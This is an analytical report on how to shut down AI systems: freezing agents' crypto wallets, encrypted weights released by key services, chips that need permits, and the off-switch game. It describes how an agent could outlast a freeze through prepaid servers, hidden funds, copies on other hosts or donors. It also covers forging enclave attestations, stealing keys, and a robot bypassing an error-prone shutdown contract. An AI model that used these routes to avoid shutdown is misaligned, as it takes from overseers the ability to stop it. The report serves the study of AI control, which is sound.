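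Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* work in a similar way on Ethereum and five other networks. Each permission specifies a spender, a token, an amount and a period. The owner can revoke it, and the application holding it can also give it up, according to the guide for AI agents from Base, a network that Coinbase started. A spend permission covers only tokens, so an agent's right to vote in an organisation or change another contract needs a separate control.

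Coinbase's *policies* cover any type of transaction, but Coinbase enforces them on its own systems rather than through a smart contract, checking each request and declining to sign those that break a rule. Its *Agentic Wallets* work the same way. They have caps per session and per transaction, keep keys in Coinbase's infrastructure, and automatically screen for risky transfers. Coinbase's developer wallets keep their keys in secure enclaves on Amazon's cloud, according to its *Security* page. Circle, the company behind USDC, lets owners set spending limits and allow or block specific recipients and contracts for an agent's wallet. It confirms each address rule with a code sent by email, which is a weak safeguard if the agent can read its owner's email.

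| System | Who refuses the payment | What the owner can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation under ERC-7710 | A contract | The powers that the delegation covers |
| Spend Permissions | A contract | One spender's allowance in one token |
| Coinbase's policies | Coinbase, by not signing | Approval for any type of transaction |

Coinbase can stop an agent by declining to sign its transactions, much as a bank stops a card. This is convenient and covers more than a contract can. But a court could order Coinbase to start signing again, and an attacker who took over its systems might be able to resume signing too. Owners who use such a wallet lose the protection against control by a single party, which was their reason for using a contract.

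It is unclear how many agents operate under limits of either sort. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* repeats the company's figure of more than 50 million transactions through x402, a protocol that programs use to pay for online services. The figure does not show how many of those transactions came from wallets with limits, or how often a limit blocked one.

Other standards deal with identity. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes ERC-8004, a proposal for three registries on Ethereum that record who an agent is, how others rate it, and whether anyone has verified its work. The paper also describes "Know Your Agent", a scheme that would let a network restrict agents with bad records. People may refuse to deal with an agent that has a bad rating, but the rating doesn't stop the agent, which could register under a new name or deal with people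 who don't check the registry.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a classification of AI agents on blockchains, lists verifying permissions as an open problem. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cautions that a blockchain does not make agents trustworthy and that off-chain controls are still necessary.

### An agent that rents its own servers

A hypothetical agent sells translations. Its wallet holds $9,000, and customers pay another $280 into it each day. The agent spends $260 a day, $200 on rented servers and $60 on another company's language model. It pays for both a week in advance, every Monday. On Wednesday, its guardian freezes the wallet.

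Within seconds, the agent loses access to the $9,000 and to anything customers later pay into the wallet. It cannot rent another server or pay anyone to help it. But it has already paid for five more days, so it keeps translating until the following Monday.

It may last longer if it has money that the wallet doesn't control. Let P be the value of what it has prepaid, F its funds elsewhere, c its daily costs, and r the daily income that reaches it by another route. If r is less than c, the agent can run for

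(P + F) / (c − r) days

After the freeze, an agent that spends $260 a day and has $1,300 prepaid can run for five days with no new income. If customers who pay it a total of $130 a day switch to a new address, it can run for ten. If they pay $260 a day or more, the agent loses its frozen savings but never runs out of money.

The agent stops when its prepaid time runs out and it can't renew. The guardian can shorten that time by limiting the agent to one payment a day, each covering no more than one day's costs, which would cut the five days to one at most. The allowed list matters too, because an agent that can pay only its suppliers can't build up F from the wallet.

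| What the agent has | Effect of the freeze |
|---|---|
| Money in the wallet | Locked within seconds |
| Services it pays for each time it uses them | Stop at the next payment |
| Prepaid servers and model access | Run until the prepaid time ends |
| Money under another key | None |
| Copies on computers that somebody else pays for | None |
| People willing to pay its bills | None |

A popular AI agent with a frozen wallet could ask its followers to pay its hosting bill. People already give money to AI agents. Hu and colleagues recount that Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey launched in 2024, asked for and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen.

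Third parties can still block some of the money an agent holds under other keys. Marino and Juels point out that the issuers of some stablecoins can freeze tokens at any address, and that exchanges can block an account when its owner tries to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Both need to know which addresses belong to the agent, and a stablecoin issuer cannot freeze ether or bitcoin.

The translation agent's guardian would do better to call the hosting company, which can switch off the servers that afternoon. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in ranking agents by four levels of independence. At the first level, a human sponsor pays for everything. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but still stops when its host shuts it down, however much money it has. At the third, it can set up copies of itself with other hosts, and it survives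 if new copies appear faster than people remove them. At the fourth, it also changes its own methods when conditions change. Freezing an agent's wallet is most useful at the third level, because the agent needs money to pay for the servers that run its copies.

It is doubtful whether any agent can support itself for long. Qu and colleagues cite one that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. The translation agent would need nine times as much. But they also mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week, which would leave the blogging agent a small profit before its other expenses. The earnings figure comes from a LinkedIn post, and they acknowledge that no good test measures both income and costs. They also cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance work in which an agent called Manus completed 2.5 per cent of projects, but that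 result predates the models of 2026.

### Contracts that nobody can recall

A blockchain can help people stop an AI, but it can also help the AI, or whoever wants to keep it running. In *How Blockchains Increase Artificial Responsibility* (2018), the law professor Adam Kolber argued that people who say they fear intelligent machines really fear machines with control, since a superintelligent program with no influence over the world would not be much of a threat. He uses *artificial responsibility* to mean the ability of machines to control important matters when people have little chance to veto their decisions or take back control.

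Bitcoin ranks surprisingly high by this measure, even though it is not intelligent, because it moves billions of dollars with nobody in charge. Kolber's main example is The DAO, where only broad agreement among the people running Ethereum could recover the stolen money. He expects such agreement to be hard to reach again and imagines worse failures, such as a hotel run by smart contracts that locks guests out of their rooms.

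A shutdown contract would itself have a lot of artificial responsibility. It is a simple program that could control whether a hospital's AI keeps running, and its designers want it to be hard to overrule. Anyone persuaded by Kolber should therefore want a shutdown contract that somebody can repair, even though a repair key weakens it.

Marino and Juels apply a similar worry to AI agents. They start from features that blockchains have by design: no government or bank controls the system, nobody can reverse a transaction, accounts don't carry their owners' names, and a contract pays automatically, so strangers can do business without trusting each other. From these they derive three dangers:

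- **Autonomy.** People may be unable to stop an agent's transactions or undo the harm.
- **Anonymity.** People may be unable to tell which agent is responsible, or that an AI is involved at all.
- **Automaticity.** An agent can attract helpers and suppliers more easily, because a contract guarantees their payment.

They illustrate all three with an agent that is told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings and launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The police might not find the agent, and even if they found it and switched it off, the contract would stay on the blockchain and keep taking money from new victims. None of the off-switches in this report, including a power cut, shuts down the contracts an AI has already published.

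The remedies Marino and Juels propose are pre-release tests of what agents can do with cryptocurrency, wallets that need a human signature, reversible transactions, closer monitoring, and kill switches in the contracts that agents publish. Kill switches work against accidents, but an agent acting to keep its contract running would leave the switch out. Pre-release testing seems more promising because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, though Marino and Juels describe the existing tests as incomplete.

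They also acknowledge that exchanges and stablecoin issuers have some control, that public records sometimes expose the people behind an address, and that the Ethereum community did override The DAO. They answer the possible objection that human criminals already run pyramid schemes on blockchains by arguing that AI agents can operate at a much larger scale and can go wrong without anyone intending it.

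*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Juels co-edited, lists unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining crypto and AI. It presents the question of which of these threats are realistic as one for research.

### Agents built so that nobody can stop them

Some developers want an agent that its maker cannot control. They run it in a secure enclave, where it holds the keys to its wallet and social media accounts. Hu and colleagues call such agents *self-sovereign*. They interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying them, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed ten recorded talks and panels. The study is a good guide to the interviewees' reasons, but nearly all of them build or finance this technology, so it is poor evidence of how many people share those reasons.

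Their main reason is that they distrust people. A developer who holds the keys to an agent's money can steal it, and one interviewee said investors feel safer when the agent has the keys because nobody can suddenly sell its tokens. Another said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". Several wanted agents that no company could censor or quietly alter. Others were thinking of organisations whose members vote on how to spend shared money. An agent could carry out the decisions at any hour, and everybody could check the payments on the blockchain.

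These are sensible reasons to keep the developer away from the money, but they don't show that the agent deserves trust. In one experiment, Spore.fun, people flooded an agent's social media feed with messages about a token until the agent treated the token as its own. An enclave doesn't prevent this, because the agent reads the messages as part of its normal work. Hu and colleagues describe a paradox in which the design replaces trust in people with trust in a language model, and the same protections then keep people from stepping in when the model goes wrong.

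By default, these agents have no kill switch. One interviewee said it is very difficult to have one inside an enclave unless somebody builds it in, and also hard to prove that an agent has stopped for good and won't start again elsewhere. Spore.fun's developers added one that makes the server stop running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. This trigger measures popularity, so an agent that became famous for doing something dangerous would keep running.

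Most of these agents are less independent than the name suggests. One interviewee pointed out that the AI models are not on the blockchain and the agents do much of their business on centralised platforms. Another said that most would stop working if somebody cut off their data feeds or access to outside software. Some also have a built-in control. A developer whose agent runs entirely in an enclave described a system in which the holder of a single key, a group of keyholders or a vote controls updates and whether the agent runs. Such a control is useful only to the extent that people can trust the enclave.

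The law may give developers a reason to leave such controls out. One developer told Hu and colleagues that his team had not launched the token linked to its agent but remained legally responsible because "we control its liveliness". If developers are liable because they can stop an agent, they can try to escape liability by giving up that power. Qu and colleagues suggest a rule that would remove this incentive. Courts could freeze or seize the agent's funds, and people who help deploy it or profit from it would stay liable, especially if they left out the required safeguards.

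## Stopping AI that runs off-chain: operators, encrypted weights and chips

Most AI systems have no blockchain wallet for a guardian to freeze. They run on ordinary servers, and their owners pay the bills through a bank. A shutdown contract can stop such a system only through an enforcer, such as a company that has agreed to obey the contract, an enclave that cannot decrypt the model's weights without a key, or a chip that stops computing when its permit runs out.

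### An operator that has promised to obey

An AI company can agree in writing to switch off a named system whenever the smart contract's state is "must stop". The blockchain proves that the order was given, but only a court or a government can make the company comply. The directors might refuse because a shutdown would ruin the business. A government that relies on the AI might order the company to keep it running. An attacker who controls the program that reads the chain could also hide the shutdown order from the company.

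A cloud provider that rents computers to the AI company usually has less to lose from a shutdown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce rules on AI hardware, says that providers can already suspend a customer's account, limit the chips it may use, or refuse to run unlicensed models. But it notes that a customer can move to a provider in a country with laxer rules, and that cloud providers don't control machines a company owns.

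Moving may not take long. A model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves. A trillion weights of one byte each fill a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy in about 13 minutes. The AI company could also run the same weights under another customer's name, because a provider can see which account is renting its computers but not which model is running on them. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, called for providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers trained large models. Some providers also have a reason to ignore such evasion, since the largest cloud companies have invested billions of dollars in AI developers that rent from them.

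Outsiders can at least check whether a data centre's power is off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests disconnecting the data centre from its main and backup supplies, and confirming this from its power draw, what inspectors know about its generators, and perhaps thermal images. Cutting all power harms other customers if the building also runs, say, a hospital's records, so the paper advises housing AI chips separately. If they share a building with other hardware, the operator can unplug only the AI chips while cameras or inspectors monitor the process.

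A power meter of this kind could serve as the oracle for a penalty. Suppose a company earns $20 million a day from a model and has locked $600 million in the contract. If the contract takes the whole deposit the first time the company refuses a shutdown order, the company has no financial reason to stop afterwards and can recover the loss with a month's income. A penalty of $25 million for each day the chips stay on would work better, because the company would lose money every day it kept running the model, but the deposit would run out after 24 days. The penalty also fails if the company moves the model to a building without a meter, or if a government repays what the company loses.

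### Weights that stay encrypted

A more ambitious design keeps the weights encrypted, so that the operator has a file it can't use. An enclave receives the key only while the contract allows the AI to run:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and hands the key to a *key service*, a group of servers that it doesn't control.
2. An enclave starts the approved program and creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one secret.
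3. The enclave sends the key service an attestation that names the program and includes the public key and a random number the service has just chosen.
4. The service checks the attestation and reads the contract's state.
5. If the state is "may run", the service encrypts the weights' key so that only this enclave can read it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and runs the model.
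7. After a set time, the program erases the key and the decrypted weights, and the enclave has to ask again.

Without the last step, the contract could prevent the model from starting again but could not stop one that was already running.

A contract can't store the key secretly, so the servers hold it. They can split it into nine shares, so that any five are enough to rebuild the key and four reveal nothing about it. Each server reads the contract independently and withholds its share when the state is "must stop". Someone who steals five shares can rebuild the key whatever the contract's state.

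The keyholders can also make a shutdown permanent by erasing their shares. If five of nine do so, the remaining four cannot rebuild the key, and every encrypted copy becomes useless. But nobody can prove that a server's owner didn't keep a backup. If the shutdown turns out to be wrongful, the company has lost a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

Encryption works only until somebody gets a decrypted copy of the weights. That copy runs on any suitable computer without a key, so the key service can't stop it by refusing later requests. Encrypting the original again with a new key doesn't affect the copy.

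The developer is the most likely to have such a copy, because training leaves the weights unencrypted unless it also takes place in an enclave. Key release therefore protects a developer from its customers better than it protects the public from the developer. Even a careful developer can lose control of weights it shares. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, note that the weights of a powerful language model leaked within a week of Meta giving academic researchers access to it.

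The enclave is also weakest against the data centre's operator, who has physical access to the servers and is the party the design is supposed to restrain. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke the attestation of Intel and AMD enclaves, and the makers replied that their products are not designed to withstand such attacks. Someone who can forge an attestation can pose as the approved program, collect the key and decrypt the weights, and needs to do so only once. Putting the machines in somebody else's guarded building would help, but enforcement would then depend on the guards.

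Others besides the operator can defeat the design. The chip's maker could sign a false attestation, perhaps because its government demanded it, and an attacker could exploit a bug in the approved program to read the weights out of the enclave.

### Chips that consume tokens

A chip that works only with permission can stop an AI no matter who owns the machine or where the weights came from. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described several ways to build one in *Crypto-fed Computation*, a post from June 2022. In the version he calls "coin-fed", a group of chips has a blockchain wallet of COMPUTE tokens. Before the chips carry out a certain number of operations, they have to *burn* some tokens by sending them to an address from which nobody can retrieve them. A regulator refills the wallet. If the regulator stops doing so, the tokens run out and the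 chips slow down or stop.

The data centre in the first section performs 10¹⁹ operations a second. If one token allows 10¹⁸ operations, the data centre uses 36,000 tokens an hour. A regulator that deposits 864,000 tokens each morning could stop the chips within a day by skipping a deposit, provided the chips had no tokens in reserve.

Aguirre was unsure how a chip could verify that a burn had taken place. An owner who controls the network could intercept the transaction, send back a false confirmation and run the chip without burning tokens. His second scheme needs no tokens. The chip sends a signed request to a separate controller, which returns a signed permission or refuses. In a third scheme, the manufacturer wires a list of locks into each chip, each of which opens with its own one-time key. This is simple enough to build directly into circuits, but the chip stops permanently once every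 lock has been used. Aguirre also pointed out that chips might request more than they need and save the surplus.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro took up the idea a year later and credited it to Aguirre. They call it *throttled AI*. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, would need a "crypto drip" of tokens to keep operating. A regulator could issue tokens to a project it has approved as safe, and the project would distribute them among its chips. If the tokens expire soon after issue, the issuer can shut down every system that depends on them by halting the supply. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to laboratory bacteria that need a rare chemical to survive and die if they escape.

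An approved project could defeat the scheme by selling spare tokens to a banned one. The regulator can prevent this by tying each token to one chip, but the token is then just a signed licence, which doesn't need a currency or a market.

Tegmark and Omohundro want the chips to be *provably compliant*, meaning that a mathematical proof shows they cannot break their rules. Such a proof covers only the attacks included in its description of the chip. The paper's problems for future research include finding a practical method for such hardware and proving that a device detects every possible physical attack. The paper also warns that if a chip destroys itself when somebody tampers with it, saboteurs could disable it by tampering. It describes the token scheme in only two short paragraphs, which don't specify how a chip would check a token or who would guard the issuer's key.

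### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin proposed a switch for most of the world's AI hardware in reply to critics of *d/acc*, his philosophy of favouring technologies that help people defend themselves without concentrating power. The critics argued that superintelligent AI might be only a few years away, so people had to slow dangerous technologies as well as accelerate good ones. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) answers that he would start with legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI. If he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", he would want the ability to cut the computing power available worldwide by about 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

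His example of how to do this has four parts:

- Every piece of industrial-scale AI hardware contains a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures a week.
- The signatures come from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. All three must sign.
- The same signatures work on every device, so there is no practical way to authorise one without authorising all of them.
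- If people want it, the devices can also demand a *zero-knowledge proof* that the signatures appeared on a blockchain. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The most distinctive part is the all-or-nothing rule, which would make exemptions difficult because the signatures work everywhere. Buterin thinks that militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and that any government passing a safety law would exempt its own. He adds that random inspections could check the hardware, and that the ability to pause would barely affect developers until somebody used it. Going online every week for a signature would also be annoying enough that people would resist extending the scheme to consumer devices.

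Because all three must sign, any one body can halt the world's industrial AI, on purpose or by accident. If each body independently fails to sign in one week out of 1,000, the hardware stops by accident about once every six years. At one week out of 100, it stops about three times every two years. Obstructing one body is enough to cause chaos, but keeping AI running against a body's wishes requires forging, stealing or extorting its signature.

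The proposal is also too blunt for most emergencies. To stop one company's model, the three bodies would have to switch off all industrial AI hardware, including what hospitals and laboratories use, so they would probably hesitate until the danger was enormous. Buterin intended the switch for dangers of that size, but shutting down a single AI requires permits that differ from device to device.

Using the same signatures for every device also makes it harder for a device to reject old ones. A shared signature can't repeat a random number chosen by one device, so it has to carry a date, and each device needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back. Numbering the signatures and letting each device use each number once wouldn't be enough, because a machine fresh from a warehouse could keep running through a pause on the previous year's signatures. Buterin leaves this problem open.

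He admits that both liability and the hardware pause "have holes" and can only be stopgaps. He expects a laptop to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. The pause is supposed to buy time for better defences against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation. He leaves out consumer hardware and settles for less than 100 per cent so that nobody has to put kill switches in laptops or force small countries to take part.

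Even a 90 per cent cut would take years to become possible, because a pause can only stop computing power that has the special chip. Suppose every new machine had one from today, total computing power doubled each year, and all the old machines stayed in use. The old machines' share would fall to 10 per cent after 3.3 years and to 1 per cent after 6.6. A pause in the first year would leave more than half of the world's computing power running.

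### Licences without a blockchain

Researchers on export controls have developed a similar mechanism, *offline licensing*, that doesn't use a blockchain. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work, measured for example in operations or memory transfers. When the chip has done that work, it shuts down or slows down until its operator obtains another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a controllable "pause button" for governments or international bodies. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because somebody can carry the licence to it on a storage device.

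The quickest way to introduce such licences is through *firmware*, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. According to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), some existing AI chips could support licences within a year. The chips would need to run only firmware that the maker has approved, block a return to older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Physical attacks might still get around the check, but according to the paper they would probably need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

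A check in firmware can fail at a single point, and Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to remove that weakness. He would scatter thousands of small *security blocks* across each chip. Every block performs some simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops performing it when its allowance runs out:

1. When the chip powers on, each block's allowance is zero.
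2. The block generates a random number and sends it out of the chip to an authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit, and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops.

The blocks count operations, so they don't need a clock. Each licence matches a fresh random number, so nobody can use it twice. The blocks store no secrets for a thief to extract. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

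An attacker has to defeat the blocks one by one without breaking the circuits around them, whereas finding one weakness is normally enough. If each attempt independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the chance of defeating all 10,000 blocks is about 1 in 22,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). If the blocks are identical, one flaw in their cryptography could open them all, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs, including one that uses no cryptography. He aims to stop a secret project with a billion-dollar budget from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, and treats a government that openly attacks its own chips as a harder case.

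The keys remain a weakness. Anyone who steals the authoriser's key can license every chip that accepts it, and nobody can change a public key wired into chips already sold. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips. If somebody destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop working permanently.

| Design | What one permit covers | How the chip rejects old permits | Use of a blockchain |
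|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's coin-fed chips | Chips that share a wallet | Burned tokens are gone | Holds and burns the tokens |
| Throttled AI | An approved project's chips | Tokens expire | None specified |
| Buterin's weekly signatures | All industrial AI hardware | Not specified | Optional proof of publication |
| Petrie's security blocks | One block in one chip | Fresh random number | None |

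### What the blockchain contributes

All four designs rely on a chip that won't run without permission, and a blockchain doesn't make that restriction any harder to bypass. Petrie's design doesn't use one. Aguirre wrote in reply to a comment on *Crypto-fed Computation* that the token and blockchain were not "integral" to his idea. They were meant to provide a public record of how much computing the chips had done.

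Such a public record lets one organisation monitor the chips while another controls them. When chips request signed permissions directly, whoever answers the requests also learns how much each chip computes. With a public record, an inspector or a foreign government can see this without being able to stop the chips. Chip owners may object because their competitors could see it too.

In Buterin's scheme, the blockchain prevents the three bodies from secretly letting only some devices run. Without it, they could announce a pause but quietly give a week's signatures to one army. The signatures would work on any device, but only the army would have them, so only its machines would keep running. If the devices require proof that the signatures were published on a blockchain, the bodies cannot give them to the army without making them available to everyone.

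The operator of an ordinary public log could issue receipts for the same purpose, but might give the army a false one. Forging proof of a finalised Ethereum block would take validators with two thirds of the stake. Ethereum therefore protects against forgery better than a single log does, though a chip that required receipts from several independent logs would get much of the same protection.

Checking a blockchain also makes the chip more complicated, because it has to verify the validators' signatures. Ethereum's rules change with its upgrades, while a chip's circuits stay the same for years. A checking program that the maker can update could follow the new rules, but it would bring back the problem of the upgrade key.

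A shutdown contract could help authorisers decide which devices receive licences. Petrie leaves that decision out of his design and mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement as possible authorisers. They could agree to issue licences only while a contract's state is "may run". But the chip would check only their signatures, so it would still run if they ignored the contract and signed anyway.

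### Location checks and Nvidia's objections

Chips with a built-in off-switch are still largely theoretical, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites a Princeton thesis from the same year on an "AI kill switch" that limits a processor's performance. Governments and manufacturers have so far put more effort into locating chips than into stopping them.

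In 2025 the American congressman Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track advanced chips and to prevent those without a proper export licence from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored that May, would let officials find a smuggled chip but not disable it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before going online.

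The usual way to locate a chip is to time its replies. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner who delays the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. It could help enforcers find chips that have stopped requesting permits, but someone would still have to unplug them in person.

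Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, spent much of 2025 arguing against off-switches while under pressure from both the United States and China. Chinese regulators summoned the company over claims that it had developed technology to track its chips and disable them remotely (Fortune, 2025). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published that August in English and Chinese, the company wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It pointed out that hospitals use them in scanners and that air-traffic radar systems depend on them.

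Nvidia's main argument is that any built-in control creates a single weakness that enemies can exploit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* quotes the company as calling this "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". According to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025), the company's example was the Clipper Chip, an American project of the 1990s that encrypted telephone calls but gave the government a way to access them. The project failed after researchers found flaws and the public objected.

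The argument has some force against permits, since even Petrie's thousands of blocks all depend on the same authoriser. It is weaker against a switch that buyers know about and is used only in large data centres. In its post, Nvidia objected especially to controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", and a scheme for industrial AI hardware could leave out the chips in scanners and radars. Nvidia also had sales in China to protect, and Chinese customers had reason to avoid chips that Americans could switch off.

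Nvidia has since yielded on tracking. In late 2025 it developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the software relies on the secure-enclave functions of Nvidia's latest GPUs. Nvidia's industry association opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 as untested and potentially unworkable. But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

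On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, for government audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026), nobody outside the company yet knows when the requirement takes effect, which chip generations it covers, or what happens to providers that refuse.

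Congress is close to making location checks compulsory. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location trackers or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users. Such a law would get manufacturers used to verifying chips after sale, which any permit scheme also needs, but it wouldn't let anyone switch the chips off.

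### Chips, computers and models beyond its reach

A licensing scheme built into new chips would not affect chips already sold. Petrie warns that new hardware takes years to design and make, and that replacing the hardware already in use takes even longer. A firmware update could add licensing to some older chips, but the owner of a dangerous AI would have good reason not to install it. Measures that stop a chip from going back to older firmware help only once the new version is running.

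The scheme also can't bind manufacturers that don't take part. Aguirre listed this among the obstacles to his proposal, since anyone can avoid outside control by buying unlocked hardware as long as somebody sells it. Stricter controls on one country's chips would give customers elsewhere a reason to buy from its competitors.

Consumer hardware is a growing gap. A model with 30 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats limits on the sale of consumer computing as a separate measure from controls on data centres. It also suggests chips that can run models but not train them efficiently. Such chips would slow the creation of dangerous AI but would not stop a dangerous model that somebody had already trained.

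Openly released weights remove two of the three enforcers. No single operator can promise to switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and there is no key to withhold. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an anonymous hacker who altered an open model and gave it the goal of destroying humanity, and they argue that normal political and corporate processes cannot prevent this. Only the chips could still stop such a model, because a chip without a permit won't run any weights, but even that would not be enough for a released model that fits on a gaming card.

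## Whether the AI itself would leave the switch alone

Operators, key services and the people who issue chip permits all make mistakes, and an AI that wanted to keep running could try to cause some of those mistakes. A shutdown contract makes an order to stop hard to cancel, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to accept the order. Computer scientists and philosophers have studied what would give an AI such a reason since at least 2015. Their models don't involve blockchains, but it is easy to add a contract to them and see what changes.

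The worry goes back to 2008, when Omohundro argued that nearly every goal gives a machine a reason to stay on, because it is less likely to achieve the goal once it is switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is off.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a design that removes this reason. Their game has two players, a human and a robot, which stands for any AI. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to her, where U may be positive or negative, and it has three options:

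- **Act at once**, bypassing the human. On average this is worth E[U], the expected value of U.
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Defer.** The robot announces the action and waits, and the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U in the first case and 0 in the second, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, deferring can't be worse on average than either of the other options. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

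Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to the human has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she vetoes the action when it would do harm. The robot therefore gains 4 by deferring.

This result requires that the robot cares only about the human's good, that she knows whether the action is good and chooses accordingly, that waiting has no downside, and that the robot is unsure of U. If the robot is certain of U, it gains nothing by asking and does better to bypass anyone who might answer wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off-switch.

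"The Off-Switch Game" points out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it can, and then decide for itself. Designers could strengthen a robot's reason to defer by making it less certain of what people want, but that would also make it less useful.

### A contract in the human's place

In a hypothetical variant of the game, which is not part of the published work, a shutdown contract takes the human's place. The contract errs with probability e, so it stops a good action with that probability and lets a bad one through with the same probability. Deferring is then worth

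0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

| Contract's error rate (e) | Acting at once | Deferring to the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

If the contract's error rate, e, is above 0.4, the robot does more good by bypassing the switch, even though it wants only what people want. A more confident robot tolerates fewer errors. If the action is good with probability p, at least one half, and the stakes are still +10 and −10, deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p. A robot that is 99 per cent sure its action is good will defer only to a contract that errs less than 1 per cent of the time.

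The two kinds of error affect the robot differently. Let w be the chance that the contract stops a good action (a wrongful trigger) and m the chance that it lets a bad one through (a missed trigger). Deferring then beats acting by

4(1 − m) − 6w

A contract that misses every emergency but never stops a good action leaves a well-meaning AI indifferent, because the AI acts the same with or without the contract. Only false alarms give it a reason to resist, and when emergencies are rare, most alarms may be false, as with the monitor described earlier.

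An automatic trigger can be worse still if it has little to do with harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when a stop comes at random, with odds that don't depend on the action's value to the human, the AI never does better by deferring than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. They compare such a stop to a lightning strike. A contract that trips when a training run passes 10²⁶ operations is much like this, because the AI learns nothing about its own conduct from the order, unless runs above the limit are more often harmful than runs below it. If five keyholders sign an order because the AI's behaviour alarmed them, the order does tell it something about its conduct, and they can publish their reasons with it.

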